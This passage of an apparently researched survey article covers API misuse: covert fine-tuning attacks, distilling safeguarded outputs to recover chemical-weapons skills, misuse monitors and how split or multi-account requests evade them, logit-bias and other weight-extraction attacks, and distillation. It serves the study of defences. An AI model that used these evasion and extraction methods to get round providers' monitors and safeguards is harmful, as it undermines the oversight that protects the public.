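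A cleverer method could do better than random blanks, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that every method that guarantees the limit makes the model less useful. How much less depends on how far the honest user's interests overlap with the attacker's. Someone researching baroque music need not lose anything, but a toxicologist who needs the same facts as a poisoner cannot learn much more than the poisoner is allowed to.

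Statisticians faced a similar problem with published records. Removing names did not protect people, because someone could combine the remaining details with other sources to identify them. Differential privacy, a method from 2006, adds noise to limit how much anyone can learn about one person.

No provider could apply the leakage limit as it stands, because the provider would need a list of all forbidden questions, an estimate of what attackers already believe, and the worst leakage that any prompt could cause. The limit also covers the worst case. A provider that aims only to stop most attackers can offer a far more useful service, but it can't guarantee a limit on how much a patient attacker will learn.

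### Training on harmless examples

Judging items one at a time also fails when customers fine-tune a model through the API. Providers may check the customers' training examples and the finished model's answers for harmful content, but Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that no check of individual items can make fine-tuning safe.

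A model's harmless answers vary in small ways, and fine-tuning can give these variations a private meaning. Similarly, two friends at a party might agree beforehand that "lovely evening" means "let's stay" and "nice evening" means "let's go", and a stranger who overheard either remark would not learn what they meant by it. Davies and colleagues need to assume that the provider allows harmless requests containing harmful text, such as a request to classify it, and that the model's normal answers vary. Both assumptions are realistic. Each training example can then be an exchange that the original model might have produced anyway, so a provider that blocked it would have to block ordinary use as well.

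The researchers, from AISI and the University of Oxford, tried this on OpenAI's fine-tuning service with banned multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two versions of the attack each produced 98.4% correct answers. The researchers then added their own monitors to check each exchange for rule-breaking and anything odd. The scores fell only to 96.7% and 82.0%, while two older attacks that used visible codes fell to 34.4% and 16.4%.

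The method conveys only two bits of information at a time, enough to choose one of four options. Davies and colleagues left longer answers to future work, and they say that the method is not the most practical way to misuse a model. Their argument doesn't rule out that a provider could look for patterns across many examples, but such a search would be expensive and prone to false alarms. They also showed that a model can learn up to nine wordings for each option, which would make a pattern harder to find.

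An attacker can also avoid the provider's fine-tuning service and train an open model instead. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, collected a protected model's answers to harmless chemistry questions and fine-tuned open models on them, a narrow use of distillation. They then scored the open models on eight chemical weapons tasks, using versions of the models that do not refuse. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the training closes:

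share recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)

W is the open model's score before training, F is its score after training, and S is the strong model's score without its safeguards. If the open model scores 2 before training and 3 after, and the strong model scores 4.5, the share is 40%.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model, Llama 3.3 70B closed 38.8% of the gap and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B closed 24.7%. Training on chemistry textbooks, or on the open model's own answers, helped little or made performance worse. Training Llama 3.3 70B on harmless answers from a newer model, Claude 4 Opus, closed 71.1% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

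In a separate comparison, training on harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap and training on harmless ones recovered 33.7%, so refusing the harmful questions removed about a third of the gain. But harmless answers from the newer model helped more than harmful answers from the older one. A developer can therefore make its permitted answers more useful to attackers just by releasing a better model.

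The gain depended heavily on the subject of the harmless questions. Questions about biology and more distant branches of chemistry recovered only 7% to 17%, so a provider might not need to restrict all of science. Kaunismaa and colleagues also tried a system guarded by an early version of Anthropic's classifiers. It refused 99.92% of their original harmless questions, but they got about the same gain from a different set of harmless questions that it answered. To prevent this, the provider would have had to refuse many everyday chemistry questions.

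These percentages are shares of a score for written instructions and don't measure how close someone is to building a working weapon. The language model that did the scoring agreed with human experts 88% of the time on which of two answers was better, but it missed about half of the mistakes that the researchers had planted. The comparison between training methods is more reliable than any single percentage.

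### Monitors that read a user's history

The obvious response is to judge the user's requests together. A provider that keeps records can review a customer's earlier conversations and notice that the same pupil asked the battery, motor and sensor questions.

Brown and colleagues tested monitors of this kind in their 2025 work on covert misuse. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. A standard classifier that saw one prompt at a time scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of the attack raised its score on those parts to 0.76.

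The simplest history monitor read the user's latest prompts, up to about 100. An attacker could defeat it by asking enough innocent questions to push the suspicious ones out of view. Another monitor addresses this by scoring every prompt, keeping the 30 most suspicious from the user's whole history, and having a model read those together. With Llama 3 70B as the reader, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller trained classifier, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. This method adds one model call per request, which takes fairly little computation. But false alarms still rose sharply when attackers mixed in many innocent questions.

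Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, uses checklists instead. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. A language model then reads the assistant's side of every conversation and ticks off any component the user has received. Ticks stay on the user's record, and the monitor flags the user once a set fraction of any one list is complete. Repeated or irrelevant questions add no ticks, and the user's stated reason for asking makes no difference.

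Magnet and two other monitors were tested on 336 cases, about half of them attacks. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. A second monitor, based on the method in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), picked out the 20 most suspicious messages and caught 72.0%. Magnet caught 75.0%, only about five more attacks than the second monitor, which is weak evidence that Magnet is better. Magnet's advantage was clearer when an attacker flooded the record with copies of one conversation. With 25 copies, Magnet caught 66% of the attacks and the second monitor caught 43%.

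Judging by Magnet's published scores, about 95% of its flags were correct in a test where half the cases were attacks. That means it raised false alarms on roughly 3.6% of harmless users. In a service with a million users, 100 of them attackers, Magnet would catch 75 attackers and flag about 36,000 innocent people. A provider could use the flags to decide whom to investigate, but it couldn't ban everyone flagged. Magnet also can't recognise an attack unless someone has written a checklist for it.

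Liao and colleagues try to solve a different part of the problem, finding the relevant conversations. Ordinary search software looks for similar meaning, so it can miss the connection between a question about batteries and one about sensors. The researchers trained a small model to match questions that serve the same hidden purpose, and it outperformed much larger general-purpose models at this task. A classifier is then applied to the matched questions together.

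Timing also matters, especially with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. A provider can't recall stolen data once an agent has sent it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on simulated records of agents at work. Each monitor could flag up to 10% of harmless records, which is already a lot for a commercial service. Most set-ups caught between 78% and 96% of the split-up attacks, but only 14% to 50% of attacks were first flagged between the agent's first harmful step and the attack's completion.

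Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Many of them fell on preparatory steps, but the pattern still suggests that the monitors often react to how a conversation sounds rather than to what the agent does. Most of the set-ups built to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of cases in which the agent had refused as soon as the harmful step came up. Pramod and colleagues add that their results do not cover attackers who deliberately try to evade a monitor.

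Having a second language model read every step of an agent's work is slow and expensive. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper monitor from the company Reflection AI. Like the probe in Anthropic's newer system, it is a small classifier that uses the served model's activations. It reads them at every token and carries information forward. The monitor caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a large language model that read the text caught 72.7%, when both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless records. With 64 simultaneous users and one additional graphics processor, the monitor reduced the system's output by 0.6%.

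### Work that the provider never sees

These monitors can only use the history that a provider has. If a customer's contract keeps its text out of the logs, there may be no history to check. Brown and colleagues (2025) assumed that a provider can trace all of an attacker's requests to one person, and Isak and Dressman assumed a single user ID. Attackers can open more accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) link related requests across accounts, but they write that this "does not solve" the problem.

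Linking accounts doesn't help if the pupil asks one provider about batteries, another about motors and a third about sensors, because each provider then ticks only one of the three items on its checklist. A monitor that requires two ticks misses the pupil, while one that requires a single tick flags everyone who asks about batteries. Isak and Dressman expect attackers would do better still by sending each step to the model least likely to refuse it, but they did not test this.

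Providers could pool their records, but this would considerably reduce their customers' privacy. They would still have no record of what people do with an open model on their own computers. In the attack that Jones and colleagues describe, the open model does all the steps that look harmful, so the provider's log contains only the harmless ones. After the training that Kaunismaa and colleagues describe, the attacker no longer needs the provider. The provider's log contains several thousand ordinary chemistry questions, and the harmful answers come later from a model that the provider does not run.

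## What do the answers reveal about the model's internals?

Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open models on a closed model's answers without learning any of its weights. Someone who could calculate those weights from the answers would have the closed model itself.

Researchers call both of these model extraction. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a copy's accuracy from its fidelity. An accurate copy gives correct answers, while a faithful copy gives the same answers as the original, even where the original is wrong. If a model for identifying birds takes every female mallard for a gadwall, a faithful copy makes the same mistake and an accurate one doesn't. A rival who wants to sell a bird app would prefer the accurate copy, but a spammer who copies a spam filter needs a faithful one because he is looking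 for the filter's mistakes.

The most anyone can recover from answers alone is a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same answer as the original on every possible input. In many networks, doubling all the weights leading into a unit and halving all those leading out of it changes none of the answers, so nobody can tell from the answers which set of weights the developer has. This doesn't protect the developer much, because an equivalent copy works just as well.

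Training a copy on the original's answers usually doesn't reproduce all of the original's behaviour. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copy reached a fidelity of only 93.4%, even though the attacker had the original's training data and settings. An attacker who wants to reproduce all of the behaviour has to solve for the original's weights.

### Solving for a small model

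For the simplest models this is school algebra. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked services that returned a probability with every answer. One common type of model, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. With two inputs, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

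which one can rearrange as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Every answer therefore gives the outsider one linear equation in three unknowns, so three suitable answers are enough to solve for them. Suppose a lender's model scores loan applications on income and debt, both measured on some standard scale. The outsider submits (0, 0) and gets a probability of 0.378, which makes the left side −0.5, so b = −0.5. The application (1, 0) returns 0.818, which makes the left side 1.5, so w₁ = 2. The application (0, 1) returns 0.182, which makes the left side −1.5, so w₂ = −1. The outsider can now calculate the model's probability for any applicant without querying it again. For an applicant at (3, 2), it is 97%.

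A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so extracting it takes d + 1 answers. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a series of such models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries, and therefore the cost, doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training.

The equations for a neural network are not linear, so the attacker has to search for weights that fit the API's answers. For a small network with 2,225 unknowns, 11,125 queries were enough to build a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs.

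One countermeasure is to return only the verdict, without the probability. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on small models. Copying neural networks and models with several possible verdicts then took up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies could still agree with the originals on over 99% of inputs.

### The last layer of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) became the first to extract any of a commercial language model's billions of weights, recovering those in the last layer.

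The layers before the last one turn the whole prompt into a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and a further step converts the logits into probabilities. The hidden vector is much shorter than the vocabulary. In Meta's first LLaMA models, h ranged from 4,096 to 8,192, while the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens.

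The logits follow a pattern because so few numbers determine so many of them. For example, a toy model might have a vocabulary of five words and h = 2, and three prompts might produce the hidden vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1).

| Word | Row of W | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| rain | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| moon | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
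| salt | 2, −1 | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| bell | 1, −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

An outsider who sees only the three columns of logits can notice that column C is twice column A minus column B. Every other prompt will also give some combination of A and B. The columns have only two independent directions, so h must be 2.

With thousands of columns and rounding errors, nobody can spot this by eye. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition, which measures how far a set of columns spreads in each independent direction. For the three columns in the table, the singular values are 9.8, 6.1 and 0. For a real model, the surplus values are tiny instead of zero, and the attacker counts the values before the sudden drop. Carlini and colleagues checked the method on six open models, and in five of them the count was within one of the true size. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 instead of 768, and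 they found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same data also reveal the matrix W, except for an unknown factor. In the toy model, columns A and B side by side equal W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. They work as a version of W because they produce all the right logits when the hidden vectors are adjusted to match. For a real model, the unknown matrix is h by h, and the attack doesn't determine it.

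No commercial API returned all the logits, so Carlini and colleagues had to collect them indirectly. OpenAI's API returned logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias that let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers added a large bias to four unlikely tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside a reference token. They then subtracted the bias to find the difference between each of the four tokens' logits and the reference token's. Repeating this for the rest of the vocabulary, four tokens at a time, gave all the logits for one prompt, apart from a shared constant that doesn't affect the probabilities.

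With OpenAI's permission, the researchers extracted the entire last layer of two older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12, and found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all four sizes. The researchers did not extract the last layers of the GPT-3.5 models, but estimated that this would have cost $2,000 for the "instruct" version and $8,000 for the chat model. People usually quote the lower figure.

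OpenAI asked the researchers to keep the GPT-3.5 sizes secret, but this did little good because another group had independently found the same weakness and published an estimate. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) gives the estimate as at most about 4,650.

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In a model with 70 billion weights, a hidden size of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, it has about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. The result was important because they had recovered exact weights at all, through two settings that looked harmless.

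### What the companies took away

The researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to their post about the work, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies restricted the use of logprobs and logit bias in the same request. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable.

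After the change, the attack needed more queries but was still possible. Without logprobs, an attacker can adjust the bias on a token until it just becomes the model's first choice, and the size of the adjustment gives the logit. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query before the change.

The change also affected customers, who had used logit bias to keep answers within a fixed format and to imitate the effects of fine-tuning. *precision extraction*, a blog post about a later attack, explains that they had also used logprobs to classify text and to detect whether a model had memorised its training data. With logprobs, a company that sorts complaints into "refund" and "repair" can read the probability of each word from a single request. Without them, it has to repeat the request and count the replies, and after 100 requests its estimate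 may still be off by five or ten percentage points. The limits affect research as well. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) measures how unexpected different statements are to a model, and the method works mainly on open-weight models because some commercial APIs return few logprobs and others none.

Carlini and colleagues also considered defences that customers would notice less. A provider can replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which preserves some of the feature's uses. It can add noise to the logits, which reduces quality somewhat. It can also widen the last layer with dummy weights, so that the attacker measures the wrong size. They tried this on GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, and made it look as if it had 1,024.

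Sources differ somewhat on which APIs still return logprobs. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still did, and only for a handful of models. A month later, *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reported that both OpenAI and DeepSeek returned logprobs for the 20 most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) returned logprobs on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many providers. Some of the disagreement probably comes from counting companies that host open-weight models, whose weights are already public. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 most commercial providers returned at most the logprob of the token the model had produced, and had stopped accepting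 logit bias.

### What outsiders have recovered since

Ellis and colleagues built an attack called NightVision that works even on the restricted APIs, because it needs only that single logprob. It uses strange prompts, such as jumbles of emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, that make a great many tokens almost equally likely to come next. The attacker sends each prompt up to a million times and records every token returned, with its logprob. Some tokens eventually appear after nearly all the prompts. Their logprobs fill a table like the one for the toy model, and its singular values again show the hidden size.

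On 32 open models, the estimates were off by 23% on average. Four were exactly right and twelve were within 10%. NightVision also measures how long a model takes to start answering prompts of different lengths, because for long prompts this time grows with the number of layers. Given the correct hidden size, it used these times to estimate the number of layers and the total number of weights to within about 53% for models with at least three billion weights.

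A typical attack used 400 billion tokens, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 method needed, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million. The largest model tested had 30 billion weights, and the researchers ran the models on their own machines. Timings would be harder to interpret on a commercial service, where traffic changes and the hardware is unknown. The restrictions of 2024 have therefore worked fairly well, leaving attackers with a rough and far more expensive measurement in place of an exact one that cost a few hundred dollars.

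Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, needed only one API call to work out the number format in which a model stores its logits. A 16-bit format can represent only certain numbers, and converting logits into logprobs shifts them all by the same amount. They searched for a shift that would put all 20 logprobs back on numbers that the format allows. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

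Outsiders can learn something about a model's size from its text alone. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models fragments of famous works such as *Alice in Wonderland* and counted how often they predicted the next word correctly. Larger models memorise more of these texts. After calibrating the method on 19 open models of known size, Nikolić used it to set lower bounds on the sizes of 21 closed ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses obscure facts for the same purpose. Ordinary benchmarks are unsuitable because training methods improve so fast that a model with 7 billion weights from 2026 can reason as well as one with 70 billion from 2023. Both methods assume that size affects recall more than differences in training do, and a developer could undermine them by training its model to recite badly.

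Nobody has completed Carlini and colleagues' partial recovery of the last layer. Most models scale the hidden vector to a standard length before the last step, which confines the logits to the surface of an ellipse in h dimensions. Knowing the shape of this ellipse would determine about half of the numbers in the unknown matrix. Finlayson and colleagues recovered it for a model with a million weights and a hidden size of 64. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that collecting enough outputs would cost over $150,000. The calculation would be a bigger obstacle, because its running time grows with the sixth power of h, so doubling h makes it 64 times as long. They estimated that it would take thousands of years for a model with 70 billion weights, though they warn that this is a long extrapolation from small cases.

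### Learning a model's behaviour with a guarantee

An outsider might not need the weights if some procedure were certain to reproduce the model's behaviour. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, prove that such a procedure exists for low-rank language models. In their proof, the outsider can submit any beginning of a text and receives a random continuation, which is close to what a text-only API offers.

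The condition concerns how much a model has to remember. The model's predictions can be laid out in a table with a column for every possible beginning of a text and a row for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The model has rank S if, wherever one divides the text into beginning and continuation, every column is a combination of the same S columns. A program that writes weather diaries by switching at random between dry spells and wet spells has a rank of at most 2, because whatever it has written so far, its predictions are a mixture of those for a dry spell and those for a wet one.

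To copy such a model, the outsider finds S representative beginnings and learns how each new word changes the mixture. Small errors in the mixture can multiply with every word until a long text becomes nonsense. Liu and Moitra's main advance is a correction, applied after each word, that stops the errors from multiplying. They prove that the number of queries grows only polynomially with S, the size of the vocabulary, the length of the text and 1/η, where η is both the largest error the outsider will accept in the probability of any event and the chance that the procedure fails.

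The theorem requires the rank to be exactly S and is useful only if S is small, but it doesn't establish that any commercial model meets these conditions. The pattern in the last layer doesn't establish this either, because it concerns the logits for one token, and converting those logits into probabilities destroys it. The number of queries could also be large. Even if it grew only with the square of the vocabulary size, a 200,000-token vocabulary would require tens of billions of queries.

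A later paper, *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), builds similar tables from logits instead of probabilities and finds that for many modern models these tables are close to low rank. It also shows how to generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an outsider can efficiently learn models of this kind. Using a simplified version of the procedure, the researchers copied a toy model of children's stories well enough to get readable sentences.

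Real models are still far from meeting the proof's conditions. The proof requires the approximation error to fall as a high inverse power of the rank. The error measured in the open model fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it would take about a thousand times the rank. The procedure also requires the logits of every token in the vocabulary, which providers no longer give out.

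### Why most of the weights stay out of reach

The limited amount of information in the answers does not protect the weights. The weights file for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b holds about 520 billion bits, and each token the model produces carries at most 17.6 bits, so an outsider would need at least 30 billion tokens of answers to recover a secret model of this size. NightVision typically uses more than ten times as many tokens to estimate one number. In practice each token reveals far less about the weights than the maximum, because much of the variation in the text comes from random sampling.

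Outsiders lack a method for recovering the layers below the last one. The attack on the last layer works because that layer only multiplies and adds. Every lower layer also includes other kinds of operations, and Carlini and colleagues say that even one of these breaks their attack. They saw no obvious way to extend it to a second layer.

Other researchers have extracted whole networks, but only small ones. Their method resembles codebreaking. They make tiny changes to an input to find the exact points at which a unit switches on or off. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered networks with 100,000 weights in several hours on one processor core, using only the networks' final output labels. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) makes this kind of attack several orders of magnitude faster,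 but its tests are still on small networks, including LeNet-5, an old design for reading handwritten digits. The OpenAI model has over a million times as many weights as the networks Chen and colleagues attacked.

Language models pose other obstacles besides their size. These attacks need inputs that can be changed by tiny amounts, but a prompt consists of whole tokens. Language models also contain components that the attacks were not designed for. Some of these gaps are closing. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) cites work by Asselineau and colleagues, presented in August 2026, that extends extraction beyond the simple switching units that most earlier attacks required. Depth is a harder problem. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points out that some units are almost always on. An attacker who sees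 only the model's output labels has to find an input that switches such a unit off, and this becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

Without logprobs, measuring a token's probability takes many requests. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes how to estimate it by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting how often the token appears. The estimates are good enough to rank texts by how likely they are. But measuring a probability of 1% to within a hundredth of its value takes about a million requests, and a probability of one in a million takes ten billion. Solving for the model's weights would require a great many such measurements, most of them more precise than this.

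None of this proves that the weights are safe. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks are infeasible to extract, but these are specially constructed to return zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, which the attacker has to find by chance. For a network with 30 units in its hidden layer and inputs of 256 possible values each, this can take around 10²⁴ queries. Nobody has proved anything similar for the models that companies sell, so a developer relies on nobody having found a way to extract the weights. That can change. The researchers who discovered the 2024 attack had known the basic idea since 2020 but took three years to realise that it worked on commercial APIs.

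For now, an outsider who wants a working copy of the model trains another model on its answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six extraction attacks on text-only APIs, and all six work this way.

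## How much of the model can be copied by training on its answers?

An outsider who distils a model starts with an open-weight model that already writes fluent text, the student, and uses the closed model, the teacher, to supply training examples. A company that wanted its own assistant for tax questions would go through four steps.

1. It collects prompts, or has a model invent them. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, started with ten trivia questions and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 more, with answers.
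2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores what comes back.
3. It throws out duplicates, garbled text and, where it can check, wrong answers. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes sets of maths and coding problems that several groups put together this way, each with at least one validated solution from the teacher.
4. It fine-tunes the student to make the teacher's answers more probable.

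The last step minimises a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the teacher's t-th token, N is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_θ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, assigns to that token given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the teacher is a reasoning model, y can include its reasoning trace (the text it writes while working through a task) before the final answer.

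Suppose the teacher answers a question about Australia with "The capital is Canberra", and the student gives those four words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The words add 0.11, 0.22, 0.11 and 2.30 to the loss, so 84% of it comes from "Canberra". Training on this example mostly teaches the student that one fact, and doesn't help it learn the capital of Kazakhstan. But if thousands of answers open politely, use lists and end with a summary, the student learns to do the same on questions it has never seen. This is why a student tends to learn a teacher's style for all questions, but its knowledge mainly on the topics the teacher was asked about. Gudibande and colleagues add that teaching a student facts it doesn't have can backfire, because it may learn to guess confidently.

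### The teacher as examiner

The teacher can also mark the student's work during reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which describes its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's score with the others in the group:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers score 9, 5, 5 and 1, their advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first answer more probable and the last one less probable.

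A simple program can mark answers to a maths problem with a known solution, but other tasks need a more capable marker. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of converting an entire codebase to another programming language while keeping every feature working. Only a highly capable model can judge the result. A company without such a model can send attempts by the model it is training to a closed model for marking. The company's model then trains on text it wrote itself and receives only a numerical mark from the closed model.

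The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes two variants in a brief also called *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). In one, the outsider asks the teacher to explain its marks and trains on the explanations. In the other, a third model learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and the student trains until the third model can no longer tell them apart.

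### The chatbots of 2023

In 2023, Stanford researchers trained an open model, Alpaca, on answers from an OpenAI model, and they seemed to have copied a commercial chatbot cheaply. Vicuna's developers claimed that their similar model had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon lose their advantage.

Gudibande and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning open models with up to 13 billion weights on as many as 150 million tokens of other people's conversations with ChatGPT. The conversations came from public websites and chat channels, so the researchers didn't need to query OpenAI's API, and no account rule could have stopped them. At first the results impressed them. About 70 crowd workers compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to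 ChatGPT's or better.

On tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving, however, the students did no better than before they were trained, and sometimes did worse. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Student | Before training | After broad conversations | After 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
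| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on the 6,000 targeted questions closed 64% of the gap between the larger student model and ChatGPT, while training on the much bigger set of broad conversations widened it by 45%.

The students had learned style from the broad set. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the model did the same 13% of the time before training, 50% after 20 million tokens, and 81% after 150 million, which is about as often as ChatGPT agreed with itself on a second try. The model needed even less data to learn an authoritative tone, which appeared in 57% of answers before training and 99% after 20 million tokens. One student's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. Crowd workers who lacked the expertise or time to check such answers liked them.

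Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation was a "false promise" and that anyone who wanted a better open model should build a better base model. But their student models were weak, and they said that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a far larger and more varied set of examples. They also expected that someone whose base model was as good as a rival's could easily copy the rival's manner and behaviour.

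### What reasoning traces added

In January 2025, DeepSeek released much better student models. It had fine-tuned several open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 examples generated with its reasoning model R1, without reinforcement learning afterwards. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved at the first attempt on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming tasks (LiveCodeBench).

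| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The larger distilled model came within about ten points of its teacher on all three tests. It also beat a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, so copying took less computation and worked better than having the student learn to reason by itself. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, outperformed the best closed models in mathematics, which DeepSeek calls remarkable, but it was far behind GPT-4o on science and programming. A small model can learn from traces how to work through a problem, but it can't learn all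 the chemistry it lacks from them.

Reasoning traces help because they include the method as well as the answer. The final answer to a competition problem may be three digits long, but R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens before answering on one set of such problems. The training loss applies to every token that the student model trains on, so the student can learn from a trace how to check a step, notice a contradiction and go back.

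Traces may not have been the only thing missing in 2023. The better students of 2025 also started from stronger base models and probably had far more data. The research group Epoch AI, which CNAS cites, estimates that R1's own fine-tuning set held 6.4 billion tokens, over 40 times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used. DeepSeek was also copying its own model and had every trace in full.

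Kaunismaa and colleagues made the clearest measurements of 2026 for a closed teacher model whose traces outsiders can't fully see. On chemical weapons tasks, harmless answers about closely related chemistry helped the student model far more than answers about biology did. This matches the pattern found with trivia questions in 2023. A modest number of well-chosen answers will pass on a good part of a narrow skill, but copying everything a leading model can do requires asking it about nearly everything.

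### Refusals and safeguards

Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models wrote less toxic text the more ChatGPT data they trained on, because they learned to decline the way ChatGPT did. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models may keep strong coding skills "while having learned little, if any, of the safety training" of the original. Both can be right, because a student learns to refuse if its training set contains refusals. Conversations that users have posted online will contain some, while a dataset of only solutions to programming problems will contain few or none. Anyone who finds refusals in the data can also filter them out. Whoever owns the student can even train the refusals away later, as other researchers did cheaply with Llama 2.

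Training a student on a teacher's answers doesn't copy the teacher's classifiers or account rules, because they are not part of what the teacher writes. DeepSeek's own service adds a "risk control system" to R1, which looks for suspicious keywords and has a second model review the flagged conversations. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this system by combining a set of risky questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates and having GPT-4o judge the responses. The system reduced the share of unsafe responses from 85.9% to 4.3%, largely by rejecting 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts outright. Anyone who runs R1 from its published weights lacks this protection unless they build a system of their own, and so does anyone who trains a student on a protected model's answers.

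### Traits in unrelated data

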